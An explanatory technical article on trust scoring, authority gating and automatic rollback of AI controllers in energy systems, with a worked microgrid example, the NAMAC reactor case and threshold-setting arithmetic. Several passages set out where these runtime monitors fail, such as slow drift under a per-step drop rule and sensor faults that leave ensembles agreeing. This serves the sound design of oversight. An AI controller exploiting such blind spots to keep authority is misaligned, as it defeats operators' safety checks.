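# Trust scoring and automated rollback for AI controllers in safety-critical energy systems

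## What are a trust score and an automatic rollback in energy control?

A trust score is a number that software computes while an AI controller is running, estimating how far operators can rely on the controller at that moment. An AI controller here is a learned program whose outputs change the setpoints or switches of physical equipment, such as the power a battery delivers or the output of a generator. In an automatic rollback, the control system responds to a score that has fallen too low by replacing the running AI configuration with either an earlier configuration that passed defined tests or a conventional controller, without waiting for a person to decide.

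A gate is a rule, applied between the score and the rollback, that converts the score into permission, restriction or refusal. It acts on the AI controller's authority, meaning the actions the controller may take without another party's approval. A program that sends commands directly to a battery inverter has substantial authority, while one that only recommends switching actions to a human operator has none.

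### Control layers and their time scales

A power system has to match supply and demand continuously, and its frequency (nominally 50 or 60 hertz) falls when demand exceeds supply. Several layers of control respond, each slower than the last. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens after a large generator fails. The spinning mass of the remaining generators immediately gives up kinetic energy, which slows the fall. Over the next few seconds, primary control, traditionally a governor on each turbine, stops the fall and holds the frequency steady, but below nominal. Secondary control then adjusts generator setpoints over tens of seconds to minutes until the frequency returns to nominal. It uses new measurements every few seconds and has an effective time constant of around 100 seconds. Dispatch is slower still and determines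 which units should run and at what output, mostly based on cost. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control*, a reference document for the North American grid, calls much the same layers inertial, primary, secondary and tertiary control.

Microgrids, which are small local networks with their own generation and storage, have a similar structure with somewhat shorter timescales. *Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating* (2025) puts primary control at milliseconds to seconds, secondary at seconds to minutes and tertiary at minutes to hours. Tertiary control normally handles power exchange with the main grid or neighbouring microgrids, according to *Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* (2026), and it can also include day-to-day dispatch. In a remote community with no grid connection or neighbouring microgrids, tertiary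 control is mostly dispatch.

Protection is separate from all of this. Protective relays watch for short circuits and similar faults, and open circuit breakers within milliseconds.

| Layer | Typical time scale | Job | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Detect faults and disconnect equipment | Fault detectors, mostly on simulated data |
| Primary control | Milliseconds to seconds | Stop frequency or voltage from running away | A few reinforcement-learning studies |
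| Secondary control | Seconds to minutes | Bring frequency and voltage back to nominal | Voltage control, battery setpoints |
| Tertiary control and dispatch | Minutes to hours | Choose which sources run, and at what output | The largest group of studies |

The layers also set deadlines for each other. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned AI assistant that would recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines. An overloaded line heats up, expands and eventually disconnects automatically. Each remedy therefore has a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. The same calculation applies to a rollback, because the replacement controller also needs time to take effect.

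### Why the fastest layers usually stay deterministic

Most proposals for AI control are for slower control tasks. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers controllers that learn by trial and error under safety constraints. It lists twenty studies on economic dispatch and sixteen on all types of stability control combined. Of those sixteen, two concern primary frequency control and three concern emergency control, where the equipment often has to act within tens of milliseconds. Research on AI for these fast layers is done almost entirely in simulation, and Su and colleagues find real-world training mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

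Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, argue that AI agents should stay out of protection and primary frequency control. Those loops need deterministic behaviour that a laboratory can type-test, which means testing once against a specification for a whole product line. An agent that chooses its data and tools at run time gives the laboratory nothing fixed to test. Zhang and Sun's team see agents as useful for decisions over minutes to days, which humans already make. The argument is weaker against an ordinary neural network with frozen weights, and the paper accepts that engineers can review, test and seal one before deployment.

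The obstacle to trusting frozen networks is the lack of a standard test regime. Utilities trust conventional relays because manufacturers put them through standard tests and certification, but machine-learning protection has no established equivalent, according to *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026). Existing research does not make up for this, since an earlier review of 119 studies by the same group found that only 16.0% used real-world data and 1.7% released code or models.

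High accuracy figures can also mislead. On a public set of 9,022 simulated episodes, Oelhaf and colleagues trained a small network that classified fault types with a score of 0.991 out of 1. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) tested fault detectors on the same benchmark but counted errors in a way closer to how a relay operates. A detector judges many short windows of data during one event, and a single wrong "trip" may be enough to open the breaker. After a fault had cleared, false-trip rates per window were low, but nuisance rates per episode were roughly a hundred times higher. The conventional reference method, which works from measured currents, also did poorly, missing 38.3% of developed faults to stay within the same allowance for false trips. The case for deterministic relays is that engineers know how they fail, not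 that they rarely fail.

Trust scoring in particular also belongs higher up because a score that needs several readings to settle cannot guard a function that must finish in milliseconds. If the gate runs once a minute, a short circuit is over long before the next comparison.

### An example plant

The example here is an invented islanded microgrid, a local network with no connection to a main grid. Its numbers are deliberately round. It has a 1 MWh battery that can charge or discharge at up to 0.5 MW, and a diesel generator that needs five minutes to start. The battery's charge must not fall below 20%. An AI controller sets the battery's power once a minute. Faster equipment handles everything between those updates. The inverter's own primary control corrects frequency, and relays deal with faults.

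Su and colleagues give the standard bookkeeping for a battery's state of charge:

SoC(t) = SoC(t−1) + (Δt / E) × (η_ch × p_ch − p_dis / η_dis)

Here Δt is the time step, E the battery's capacity, p_ch and p_dis the charging and discharging power, and the two η terms the charging and discharging efficiencies. Setting both efficiencies to 1 simplifies the arithmetic but makes the battery look slightly better than a real one. One minute at full power then changes the charge by 0.5/60 MWh, or 0.83 percentage points. A diesel start takes five control steps, during which a battery at full discharge loses 4.2 points. At that rate, a full battery reaches its floor after 96 minutes.

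### One cycle of the mechanism

Each minute, the system measures the battery's charge, the load and the frequency. The AI controller uses these measurements to compute an action, such as discharging the battery at 0.3 MW. Before the command reaches the inverter, separate software computes the trust score and passes it to the gate.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, specify this step completely enough to follow by hand. Their score combines three quantities between 0 and 1, namely trust T, operational stability S and contextual risk R:

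g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scale into six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5. The levels are abstract, so suppose the microgrid's designers let the AI controller set battery power only at level 3 or above.

In a normal minute T might be 0.70, S 0.75 and R 0.20. The score is 0.535, which is level 3, and the command goes through. A minute later a sensor starts to malfunction, the values change to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, and the score falls to 0.24. This drop of 0.295 exceeds the 0.10 that the rule allows between two readings, so authority falls at once to level 1. The gate blocks the new command, and a simpler fallback controller takes over the battery.

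Regaining authority is slower. To move up one level, the score must reach the next cut-off plus a margin of 0.05 for three readings in a row. To return from level 1 to level 3, the controller needs three readings of at least 0.40 and then three of at least 0.55. Even if it recovered instantly and completely, it would not regain control of the battery until the sixth good reading, after about six minutes. Its original score of 0.535 was enough to hold level 3 before the fault but would not be enough to regain it. Engineers call this kind of gap hysteresis and use it to stop control from switching back and forth around a single threshold.

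These weights and thresholds are design choices that Shihab and colleagues did not calibrate on any plant. When they ran the rule on 100 synthetic traces with a sudden degradation, it cut authority in the same interval as the degradation. A symmetric rule, which required three readings to cut or restore authority, took two intervals longer. The example microgrid loses up to 1.7 points of charge in two intervals, which is tolerable in the middle of the range but less so near the floor. *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for retail software, has the same asymmetry. It cuts authority immediately but restores it one level at a time, and only after a fresh check of whatever the incident affected.

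Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes that low confidence may reduce an AI system's autonomy, but high confidence never removes the need for an independent check. In the microgrid, the 20% floor would be such a check, so the gate should block any command that would break it, whether the trust score is 0.3 or 0.9.

The last step is to log each change of authority. Zabolotnii's record includes the time, the result of every check, the versions of the rules and components in force, a fingerprint of the input and the reason for the change. He treats a missing record as an operational failure in itself. For AI agents in energy systems, Zhang and colleagues also propose saving the input data, model version and random seed, much as utilities already keep fault recordings. Without these records, nobody can establish afterwards whether a rollback was justified.

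### Three meanings of "rollback"

People use the word for three different operations, and only two of them are available on a real plant.

One kind of rollback restores an earlier version of the software or model. It should restore a validated configuration, which is a stored set of model, parameters, limits and software that passed defined tests for stated plant conditions. This is ordinary computing practice, but anything the system saves between the start of a fault and its discovery may already be corrupt. *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem for saved controller data in systems under sensor attack. It proposes holding each saved state in a buffer until the detection window has passed, and cites one detector that needs a window of 100 seconds. The paper covers stored data rather than AI models, but the same problem applies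 to models, because the most recent saved version may contain the fault that triggered the rollback.

Another is to hand control to a different controller without restoring anything, as in the cycle above. A simpler program, perhaps a fixed rule for running the diesel generator and the battery, takes over from the AI controller.

The remaining meaning of rollback is returning the plant itself to an earlier physical condition, which works in a simulator. In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents plan switching, battery use and load cuts for a network with voltage or overload problems. One agent tries the plan on a sandboxed copy of the network, and another reverts the changes if the plan fails. Reverting is easy because the copy is a set of numbers in memory.

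No command can return a real plant to an earlier physical state. Suppose the microgrid's AI controller discharges the battery at full power for twelve minutes, taking it from 40% to 30%. The control system can reload the configuration from twelve minutes ago, but the battery will still be at 30%. Getting back to 40% takes at least another twelve minutes of charging at full power, and the island may not have the surplus power to do it. Burnt diesel cannot be recovered. Kong and colleagues write that physically rolling back a plant usually carries considerable overhead and is infeasible for irreversible processes.

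They roll the *estimate* of the plant forward instead. Starting from the last trustworthy state, N steps ago, the software applies every control input since then to a model of the plant:

x̂(k) = Aᴺ x̄(k−N) + Σ Aⁱ⁻¹ B u(k−i), summed over i = 1 to N

Here x̄ is the saved state, u is the recorded inputs, A describes how the plant evolves, and B describes how it responds to inputs. For the battery, this means subtracting the logged discharge from the old 40%. The error bound grows with N, so the method suits short gaps. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to nonlinear systems with nested control loops, tests it on a simulated ground robot, and derives a limit on how long a sensor fault may last before the estimate becomes too poor to use.

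A restored controller therefore has to start from the plant as it is now. A configuration that was safe at 40% charge may not be safe at 22%. A "safe prior state" is a configuration that has passed validation and can also keep the plant safe from its present condition.

### The two errors

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false rollback removes an AI controller that was working acceptably, which in the microgrid might mean starting the diesel generator unnecessarily. A missed detection is a controller fault that does not trigger a rollback in time, so the AI controller keeps draining the battery towards its minimum allowed charge. A safety-envelope monitor, which checks the plant's condition rather than the AI, or an interlock, which trips equipment at a measured limit, may still catch the problem later.

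The rule from Shihab and colleagues can easily produce a missed detection because it restricts authority only when the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step. A score that falls by 0.09 every minute never triggers it, however low the score gets.

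## What does a trust score measure?

The scoring rule in the previous section took a trust value T as an input, and the worked example assumed values of 0.70 and 0.40. No instrument measures trust, so real software has to compute T from something observable, such as how much several models disagree, how far the current input lies from the training data, or how well earlier predictions matched what the plant then did. Designers can also include evidence from before deployment. These are all proxies for whether the controller's next action will be acceptable, which is what operators want to know, and each one misses certain faults.

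### Disagreement between models

A neural network produces an answer for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. To estimate how well the data support an answer, engineers can train an ensemble of several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random values. Training pulls the networks towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but their answers diverge where data are missing. The spread of the answers estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from limited knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from random variation in the plant itself, such as clouds passing over solar panels, and collecting more training data does not reduce it.

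Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023), in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, measure the spread as a standard deviation:

σ(x) = √[ (1/M) Σ μₘ(x)² − μ̄(x)² ]

Here M is the number of networks, μₘ(x) is network m's output for input x, and μ̄(x) is the average output. Suppose five copies of the microgrid's AI controller recommend discharging the battery at 0.28, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.31 MW. The average is 0.30 MW and the spread is 0.011 MW. At another time they recommend 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50 MW. The average is still 0.30 MW, but the spread is now 0.164 MW, so the copies agree much less on the same average command.

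Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation than an ensemble because only one network has to be trained. The software runs that network many times on the same input, switching off randomly chosen neurons each time, and M in the formula becomes the number of runs. Wang and colleagues caution that this can considerably underestimate the uncertainty. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, uses ensembles and dropout together on a simulated distribution network and switches control to a conventional optimiser when disagreement is high.

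There is decent evidence that disagreement rises with error. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) describes five networks that predict how fast a fusion plasma's vertical instability will grow. The average error in this growth rate was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases where the networks disagreed least, and 18.3 in the quarter where they disagreed most. The researchers also trained networks on data from one machine, Alcator C-Mod, and applied them to simulated states of another, SPARC. The score flagged 67% of those states as unfamiliar, compared with 12% when the training data included SPARC. Leaving some of the other states unflagged may have been correct, since the researchers had picked states whose basic parameters overlapped with C-Mod's.

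The weakness of this kind of score is that all the networks learn from the same data, so if the data are wrong, the networks can agree on a wrong answer. In the fusion study, a physics solver supplied the "correct" growth rates, and the spread between networks does not measure the solver's errors. Sensor faults cause a similar problem. If the microgrid's charge sensor sticks at 60% while the battery runs down to 25%, all five networks receive an ordinary input and may well agree to keep discharging. An attacker who can alter the readings could produce the same effect.

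### Distance from the training data

Another approach examines the networks' input instead of their answers. The simplest version checks whether each measurement lies within the range it had in training. Wang and colleagues decided against this for their reactor because the measurements are physically related, and a range check doesn't account for those relationships.

The microgrid has a tie of this kind. Discharging at 0.3 MW lowers the battery's charge by 0.5 percentage points a minute. A power reading of 0.3 MW is normal and so is an unchanged charge, but the two together are impossible. The Mahalanobis distance, a common measure, can pick this up:

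D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

μ is now the average training input, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. For a single measurement, D is just the number of standard deviations from the average. For several, it grows quickly when a combination breaks the usual pattern. The stuck charge sensor would therefore show up, provided the designers included the change in charge among the inputs.

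Distance from the training data is a rough guide to error. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare whole sets of simulated reactor data with the training set. Error tended to rise with divergence (a correlation of 0.54), but there were only three test sets. One was about eleven times as far from the training data as another, yet their average errors were almost the same, at 0.34 °C and 0.35 °C.

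Distance measures can also fail because many of them use a network's internal features, not the raw input, and those features depend on what the network has learned. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used the Mahalanobis distance between features to pick out pictures of dogs. The distance scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had not needed to separate cats from dogs in training, so their features overlapped. Li and colleagues also object to uncertainty scores, which estimate how unsure a model is between the labels it knows. A model can be quite sure of the wrong label for something it has never encountered, and they argue that ensembles do not fix this.

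That evidence comes from image classification. Grubbs, Shuppy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of a Digital Twin* that standard AI-safety tests are mostly for classifiers of static data, while the reactor models they studied predict continuous quantities over time. The numbers therefore do not carry over to energy control, but the underlying problem probably does, because a controller that was never trained on winter storm data may have no internal feature that distinguishes a winter storm.

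### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different things

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study cameras that help aircraft land. They distinguish among the operating conditions that designers specified, those that the training data represent, and those in which the model performs acceptably. A model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones.

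Both cases can arise in the microgrid. Suppose a festival produces a load pattern that never occurred in training. The five networks disagree about whether to discharge at 0.1 or 0.2 MW, but the battery is 80% full and either would be fine, so removing the AI controller would be a false rollback. The second case could arise on an ordinary winter evening, with the battery at 22% and hundreds of similar evenings in the training data. If training rewarded the controller too strongly for saving diesel, all five networks may agree on full discharge. The disagreement and distance scores would both be excellent, even though the battery would reach its 20% floor in 2.4 minutes and the diesel generator takes five minutes to start.

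In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues concluded from image experiments that good detection of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They propose judging a monitor by how many of the model's wrong predictions it catches. This seems clearly right for a rollback gate, since operators care about unfamiliar inputs only because they can lead to bad actions.

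### Predicted against measured behaviour

If the controller, or a model alongside it, predicts the effect of each action, software can wait and compare the prediction with what happened. Lin and colleagues define the mismatch as

ζ = ε / y(0)

where ε is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and measured values over the period, and y(0) is the value at the start. This catches errors from many causes, including worn equipment and a flawed model, as long as they show up in the measurements.

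Dividing by the starting value can make serious errors look small. Suppose the microgrid's battery has aged and holds 0.75 MWh instead of 1 MWh. The controller discharges it at 0.3 MW from 40% charge. A prediction made at the start puts the charge at 25% after half an hour, but by then the battery has reached its 20% floor. The mismatch ζ over that half hour is only about 7%, so a gate with a 10% limit would not have acted.

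The comparison also comes late, because it can only be made after the action has taken effect. It tests only whether the prediction was accurate, so a controller that correctly predicts it will drain the battery gets a perfect score.

### NAMAC, a nuclear example

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) is a research system that combines several of these scores. It recommends actions to reactor operators but has no authority to take them itself. Its developers tested it on a computer model of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. In the test accidents, one of the two main sodium pumps loses speed, and NAMAC calculates when and how much to speed up the other.

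NAMAC relies on neural networks that its developers call digital twins. A diagnosis twin estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which no sensor measures. A prognosis twin predicts how this temperature and the core's power would change under each possible action, and other software ranks the actions. In one run by Lin and colleagues, a pump began to fail at 10 seconds, and the simulation paused at 20 seconds for NAMAC to recommend one of 245 feasible actions. It recommended speeding up the healthy pump from 68 seconds onwards and predicted a peak fuel temperature of 608.7 °C, below the operating limit of 685 °C.

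The discrepancy checker then compares prediction with outcome, using the ζ formula for both core power and fuel temperature. If either mismatch exceeds its limit, the checker sends a SCRAM signal, the command for rapid reactor shutdown. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) describes the first version of the system, which already worked this way. In the run above, the mismatches at 100 and 200 seconds were between 0.4% and 0.9%, so operation continued. Lin and colleagues also tested 46 different pump failures. The mismatch exceeded the limit in three of them, all of which were complete losses of pump torque at the fastest rate.

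Lin and colleagues set the limit at 10% "for demonstration purposes". That looks loose, because 10% of the study's normal fuel temperature of 600 °C is 60 °C, and the whole margin up to the operating limit is 85 °C. The test was also easier than a real reactor would be, because the same simulator produced the training data and stood in for the plant. Differences between the simulator and EBR-II therefore could not appear as mismatches.

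To identify unfamiliar states, NAMAC's data coverage assessment computes the spread σ for the diagnosis twin and classes a state as "not covered" when σ exceeds a threshold. When Wang and colleagues tested the assessment, they defined the states that were really covered as those where the twin's error was small. In effect, they tested it as an error detector, much as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

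The assessment worked well for a simple network. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds so that 99% of the training data fell below them, and used dropout to compute the spread. The assessment wrongly passed 125 of 6,376 simulated states with large errors and needlessly flagged 197 of 4,295 states with small errors. Of the needless flags, 98 came from accidents in which nobody sped up the second pump, which were quite unlike the training data. The network's temperatures for these 98 states were accurate, but Wang and colleagues still consider the states uncovered because the network had the overall trend wrong and its predictions only happened to cross the true values.

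The same method did worse on a more complex network with a memory of earlier time steps. With an ensemble of ten such networks, the assessment failed to flag 978 of the 8,129 states with large errors, or 12%. Wang and colleagues then adjusted both the threshold for a large error and the spread that triggers a flag, weighting a missed error three times as heavily as a needless flag. After that, the assessment missed 3 large errors and raised 86 needless flags among 11,578 states. These figures are probably too good, because the tuning and the final count used the same 14 simulated accidents. The best threshold for the spread was also far above any spread in the training data, so no one would have chosen it from the training results alone.

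### How NAMAC's trust came out at 79%

Wang, Lin and Dinh joined the two components in *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2024). If the reactor is in a state that the diagnosis twin does not cover during a check, the checker now assumes that the mismatch is over the limit and sends the shutdown signal. An unfamiliar but harmless state would therefore shut the reactor down. They also calculated how far operators should trust NAMAC's recommendations, once from evidence gathered during development and once from checks made during operation.

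The development figure is a weighted average of grades. Wang and colleagues graded eight properties of the system, such as how well experiments had validated the simulator, and used their judgement to convert the grades into numbers (100% for high, 70% for medium and 20% for low). The training data scored 45% (weight 0.4), the training process 85% (weight 0.3), and the assessment of the twins 20% (weight 0.2). Requirements, which they assumed to be fully satisfactory, had the remaining weight of 0.1, giving the twins a score of 57.5%. They also assumed that the system's overall structure was fully adequate. The final figure was 70%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.7 on the twins and 0.3 on the structure. More than half of the 70 points therefore come from what they assumed and did not assess.

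Evidence of this kind can expose weaknesses that no runtime score would catch. Here it showed that nobody had checked the simulator's fuel temperatures against measurements. But it stays the same whatever happens in the plant, so it cannot reveal a fault that begins during operation.

To calculate the runtime figure, Wang and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a diagram of claims in which each claim's probability depends on the claims that support it. The top claim, that NAMAC can provide correct recommendations, holds only if every supporting claim holds, so the calculation consists of multiplying six numbers.

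| Supporting claim | Probability | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The limit on core-power mismatch is right | 0.9 | Judgement |
| The limit on fuel-temperature mismatch is right | 0.9 | Judgement |
| Working sensors measure core power correctly | 1 | Assumption |
| In a covered state, the twin estimates fuel temperature correctly at the check | 0.99 | Simulated tests |
| In covered states, its earlier cladding temperatures are trustworthy | 0.99 | Simulated tests |
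| In covered states, its earlier fuel temperatures are trustworthy | About 1 | Simulated tests |

0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 ≈ 0.79

The two values of 0.9 account for nearly all of the trust score's shortfall from 100%. The score would be 98% if both were 1 and 63% if both were 0.8. Wang and colleagues chose 0.9 because the 10% limits came from expert judgement and still needed validation, so the score mostly reflects their confidence in those limits.

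Wang and colleagues' sensitivity analysis supports the same conclusion. They varied each of the six numbers over a plausible range and calculated how much each contributed to the variation in the result. The two judgements about limits contributed most, but they had a range of 0.8 to 1, while the others had much narrower ranges, such as 0.94 to 1. When all six varied from 0.8 to 1, they contributed equally. The two judgements therefore dominated because so little is known about the limits, and different ranges for the sensors or the twin would change the ranking.

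The 79% also applies only while every check passes. The network contains six pieces of live evidence, including whether each mismatch is below its limit and whether the sensors work. Each is either true or false, and if any is false, the score is zero. The score therefore works like a checklist, with only two possible values, 0 and 79%. Wang and colleagues note that 79% may be a lower bound, because the calculation gives no credit when a supporting claim fails but the recommendation happens to be right. But the figure is generous in one respect, because the study assumed that sensor-failure detection, which NAMAC does not yet have, would work reliably.

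The 70% and 79% figures come from different evidence, and one is an average while the other is a product, so they do not show that NAMAC became more trustworthy in operation.

### Does a score of 0.9 mean right nine times in ten?

A trust score is calibrated if, for example, a controller that scores 0.9 is right about 90% of the time. Checking this requires collecting the occasions when the score was about 0.9 and counting how often the controller was right. The values of 0.99 in the NAMAC calculation come from counts like this, at least in simulation. The values of 0.9 do not, and Wang and colleagues did not test the final 79% against outcomes. Such a test would first require a definition of "right", which could affect the result. In the 46 pump failures that Lin and colleagues simulated, predictions of what an action would do met the accuracy requirement in 96% of cases on average, but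 predictions of the rewards that NAMAC uses to rank actions met it in only 67%.

A gate needs a score that is lower when the controller is about to go wrong, and calibration alone does not ensure this. If a controller acts acceptably 90% of the time, a constant score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but useless for rollback because it never falls. The score must also be calibrated if designers want to read it as a probability or multiply it by other probabilities, as in the NAMAC calculation.

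For a model that predicts a quantity, the usual test uses intervals. A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. The expected calibration error averages the gap over K such levels:

ECE = (1/K) Σ |cₖ − nₖ|

nₖ is the stated level, such as 0.90, and cₖ is the share of true values that actually fell inside. The fusion study measured this as conditions moved away from the bulk of the training data. On C-Mod, the 90% intervals contained the solver's value 89.2% of the time. On simulated SPARC states the figure was 86.8%, and on the most extreme of those it was 81.4%. The calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.047 and then 0.089. The intervals did get wider in unfamiliar conditions, but not by enough, and the share of misses went from about one in nine to nearly one in five.

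Calibration breaks in this way because a score is calibrated only for a particular set of conditions. Suppose the microgrid's engineers find that in summer, when the score is 0.9, the controller's actions are acceptable 90% of the time. Then the island installs electric heating. The formula still produces 0.9 on many winter evenings, but the controller's actions may now be acceptable on only 70% of them. The engineers would have to count the acceptable actions again to discover this.

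Correcting the score beforehand has limited benefit. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides a classifier's raw outputs by a single number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a calibration set. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests it on models that interpret satellite images. When the calibration set contained only clear images, the correction did not improve calibration on cloudy ones, and in one case the calibration error rose from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles improved calibration slightly under moderate cloud but worsened it for one model under heavy cloud.

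Including unfamiliar data when fitting the correction does seem to help. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), corrections fitted this way did best under changed conditions but were sometimes less well calibrated in normal ones. These results come from image data and may not hold for energy plants. If they do, the microgrid's engineers would have to accept a somewhat less accurate score on ordinary days to get a more reliable one when the load is unlike anything in the records.

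## Where should the rollback threshold be set?

The right threshold depends on how likely a fault is and how much each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that the AI controller has a fault, given its current score. Rolling back costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, where C_false is the cost of a false rollback. Leaving the controller in charge costs p × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the cost of a missed detection. Rolling back is cheaper when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

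p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for classifiers in general. If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false rollback, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the gate should remove even a controller that is 99.8% likely to be fine.

Measuring costs from different starting points is an easy mistake to make. Elkan gives the example of a well-known credit data set that assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but not to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The same mistake can occur in the microgrid. If a rollback starts the diesel generator, the generator burns the same fuel whether or not the AI controller was faulty. If that fuel costs 1 unit and an undetected fault costs 1,001, C_miss is 1,000 rather than 1,001,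 because catching the fault would also have meant running the diesel.

Elkan also lets the costs vary from case to case, as in card fraud, where the loss is the size of the transaction. A bad discharge command does little harm when the microgrid's battery is 80% full but could black out the island when it is 22% full. If the cost ratio is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, the threshold should fall from about 1% to about 0.01%, so no fixed threshold is right for both.

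### Rare faults and frequent checks

The probability p is usually much smaller than people expect, because faults are rare and the gate checks very often. The microgrid's gate makes 525,600 decisions a year. Suppose it raises an alarm in 0.1% of the minutes when the AI controller is working properly. That is about 526 false rollbacks a year. Suppose also that one real fault occurs each year, lasting a single minute, and that the gate detects it 95% of the time. The share of alarms that are real is

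p = 0.95 / (0.95 + 525.6) ≈ 0.18%

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the gate should still roll back on every alarm under the rule, since 0.18% is above the threshold of 0.1%. At a ratio of 100, the threshold is about 1%, so the gate should ignore the alarm. The yearly totals support both choices. False alarms cost 526 units at either ratio, but rollbacks prevent an average of 950 units of loss at the higher ratio and only 95 at the lower one. At the lower ratio, the island would therefore be better off without the gate. The break-even ratio is about 553, so the microgrid's designers only need to know whether the ratio is above or below that, not the precise cost of a blackout.

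*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the same problem for computer security, assuming an installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches everything needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its detection rate to 70% only reduces that share to 58%. In both this example and the microgrid, the false-alarm rate affects the share of real alarms far more than the detection rate does. For the microgrid, raising detection from 95% to 100% increases the share from 0.18% to 0.19%, while cutting false alarms tenfold increases it to 1.8%. For half of the microgrid's alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about two in a million.

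Rare faults also distort scores that are meant to be probabilities. Engineers may train a fault detector on data in which half the examples are faulty, because real faults are too scarce to learn from. An output of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. Elkan gives a correction for a different fault rate, which amounts to multiplying those odds by the ratio of the new odds of a fault to the old. If there is one faulty minute a year, odds of 9 to 1 become about 1 to 58,000. The detector's output would have to reach 0.998 before the true probability of a fault reached 0.1%. The correction also assumes that real faults look like the ones in the training data.

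### Waiting for more evidence

Most faults last longer than a minute, so the gate can wait for more readings before it acts. The simplest way is a persistence rule, which requires m alarming readings in a row. If each reading has an independent probability a of crossing the threshold, the average wait is

(1 − aᵐ) / ((1 − a) × aᵐ)

*Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation* (Wang and Chen, 2014) uses this formula for the detection delay of ordinary plant alarms. For a fault that crosses the threshold in 95% of readings, the delay is 1.1 minutes if one reading triggers the alarm, 2.2 if it takes two in a row and 3.3 if it takes three. With a = 0.001, the formula gives 1,000 minutes between false alarms for one reading and 1.9 years for two in a row. One extra minute of delay appears to cut false rollbacks from 526 a year to one every two years.

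Short-lived noise can trigger many alarms, as Wang and Chen found in a study of a thermal power plant in Shandong that did not involve AI. An alarm sounded whenever the highest and lowest readings from 54 temperature sensors on a generator differed by more than 8 degrees. It sounded 1,117 times in 24 hours, each time for less than six seconds. Requiring the difference to stay above 8 degrees for six consecutive one-second readings would have prevented all of these alarms.

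The delay is much longer for faults that only sometimes cross the threshold. At a = 0.5, requiring two alarming readings in a row delays the alarm by 6 minutes on average, requiring three delays it by 14, and requiring five delays it by 62. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, analyses a looser rule that requires only some of the last n readings to be alarming. Requiring two of the last three shortens the delay from 6 minutes to 4.7 but roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

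A persistence rule also throws away information, because it treats a reading just over the threshold and one far beyond it as equal. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

S = max(0, S + x − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

Here x is how far the current reading is from its normal average, in standard deviations, with positive values meaning worse. Subtracting k pulls the total back towards zero during normal operation, and the max stops it from going below zero, so earlier good readings can't offset later bad ones. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift designers want to detect, which gives the shortest detection delay for a given rate of false alarms.

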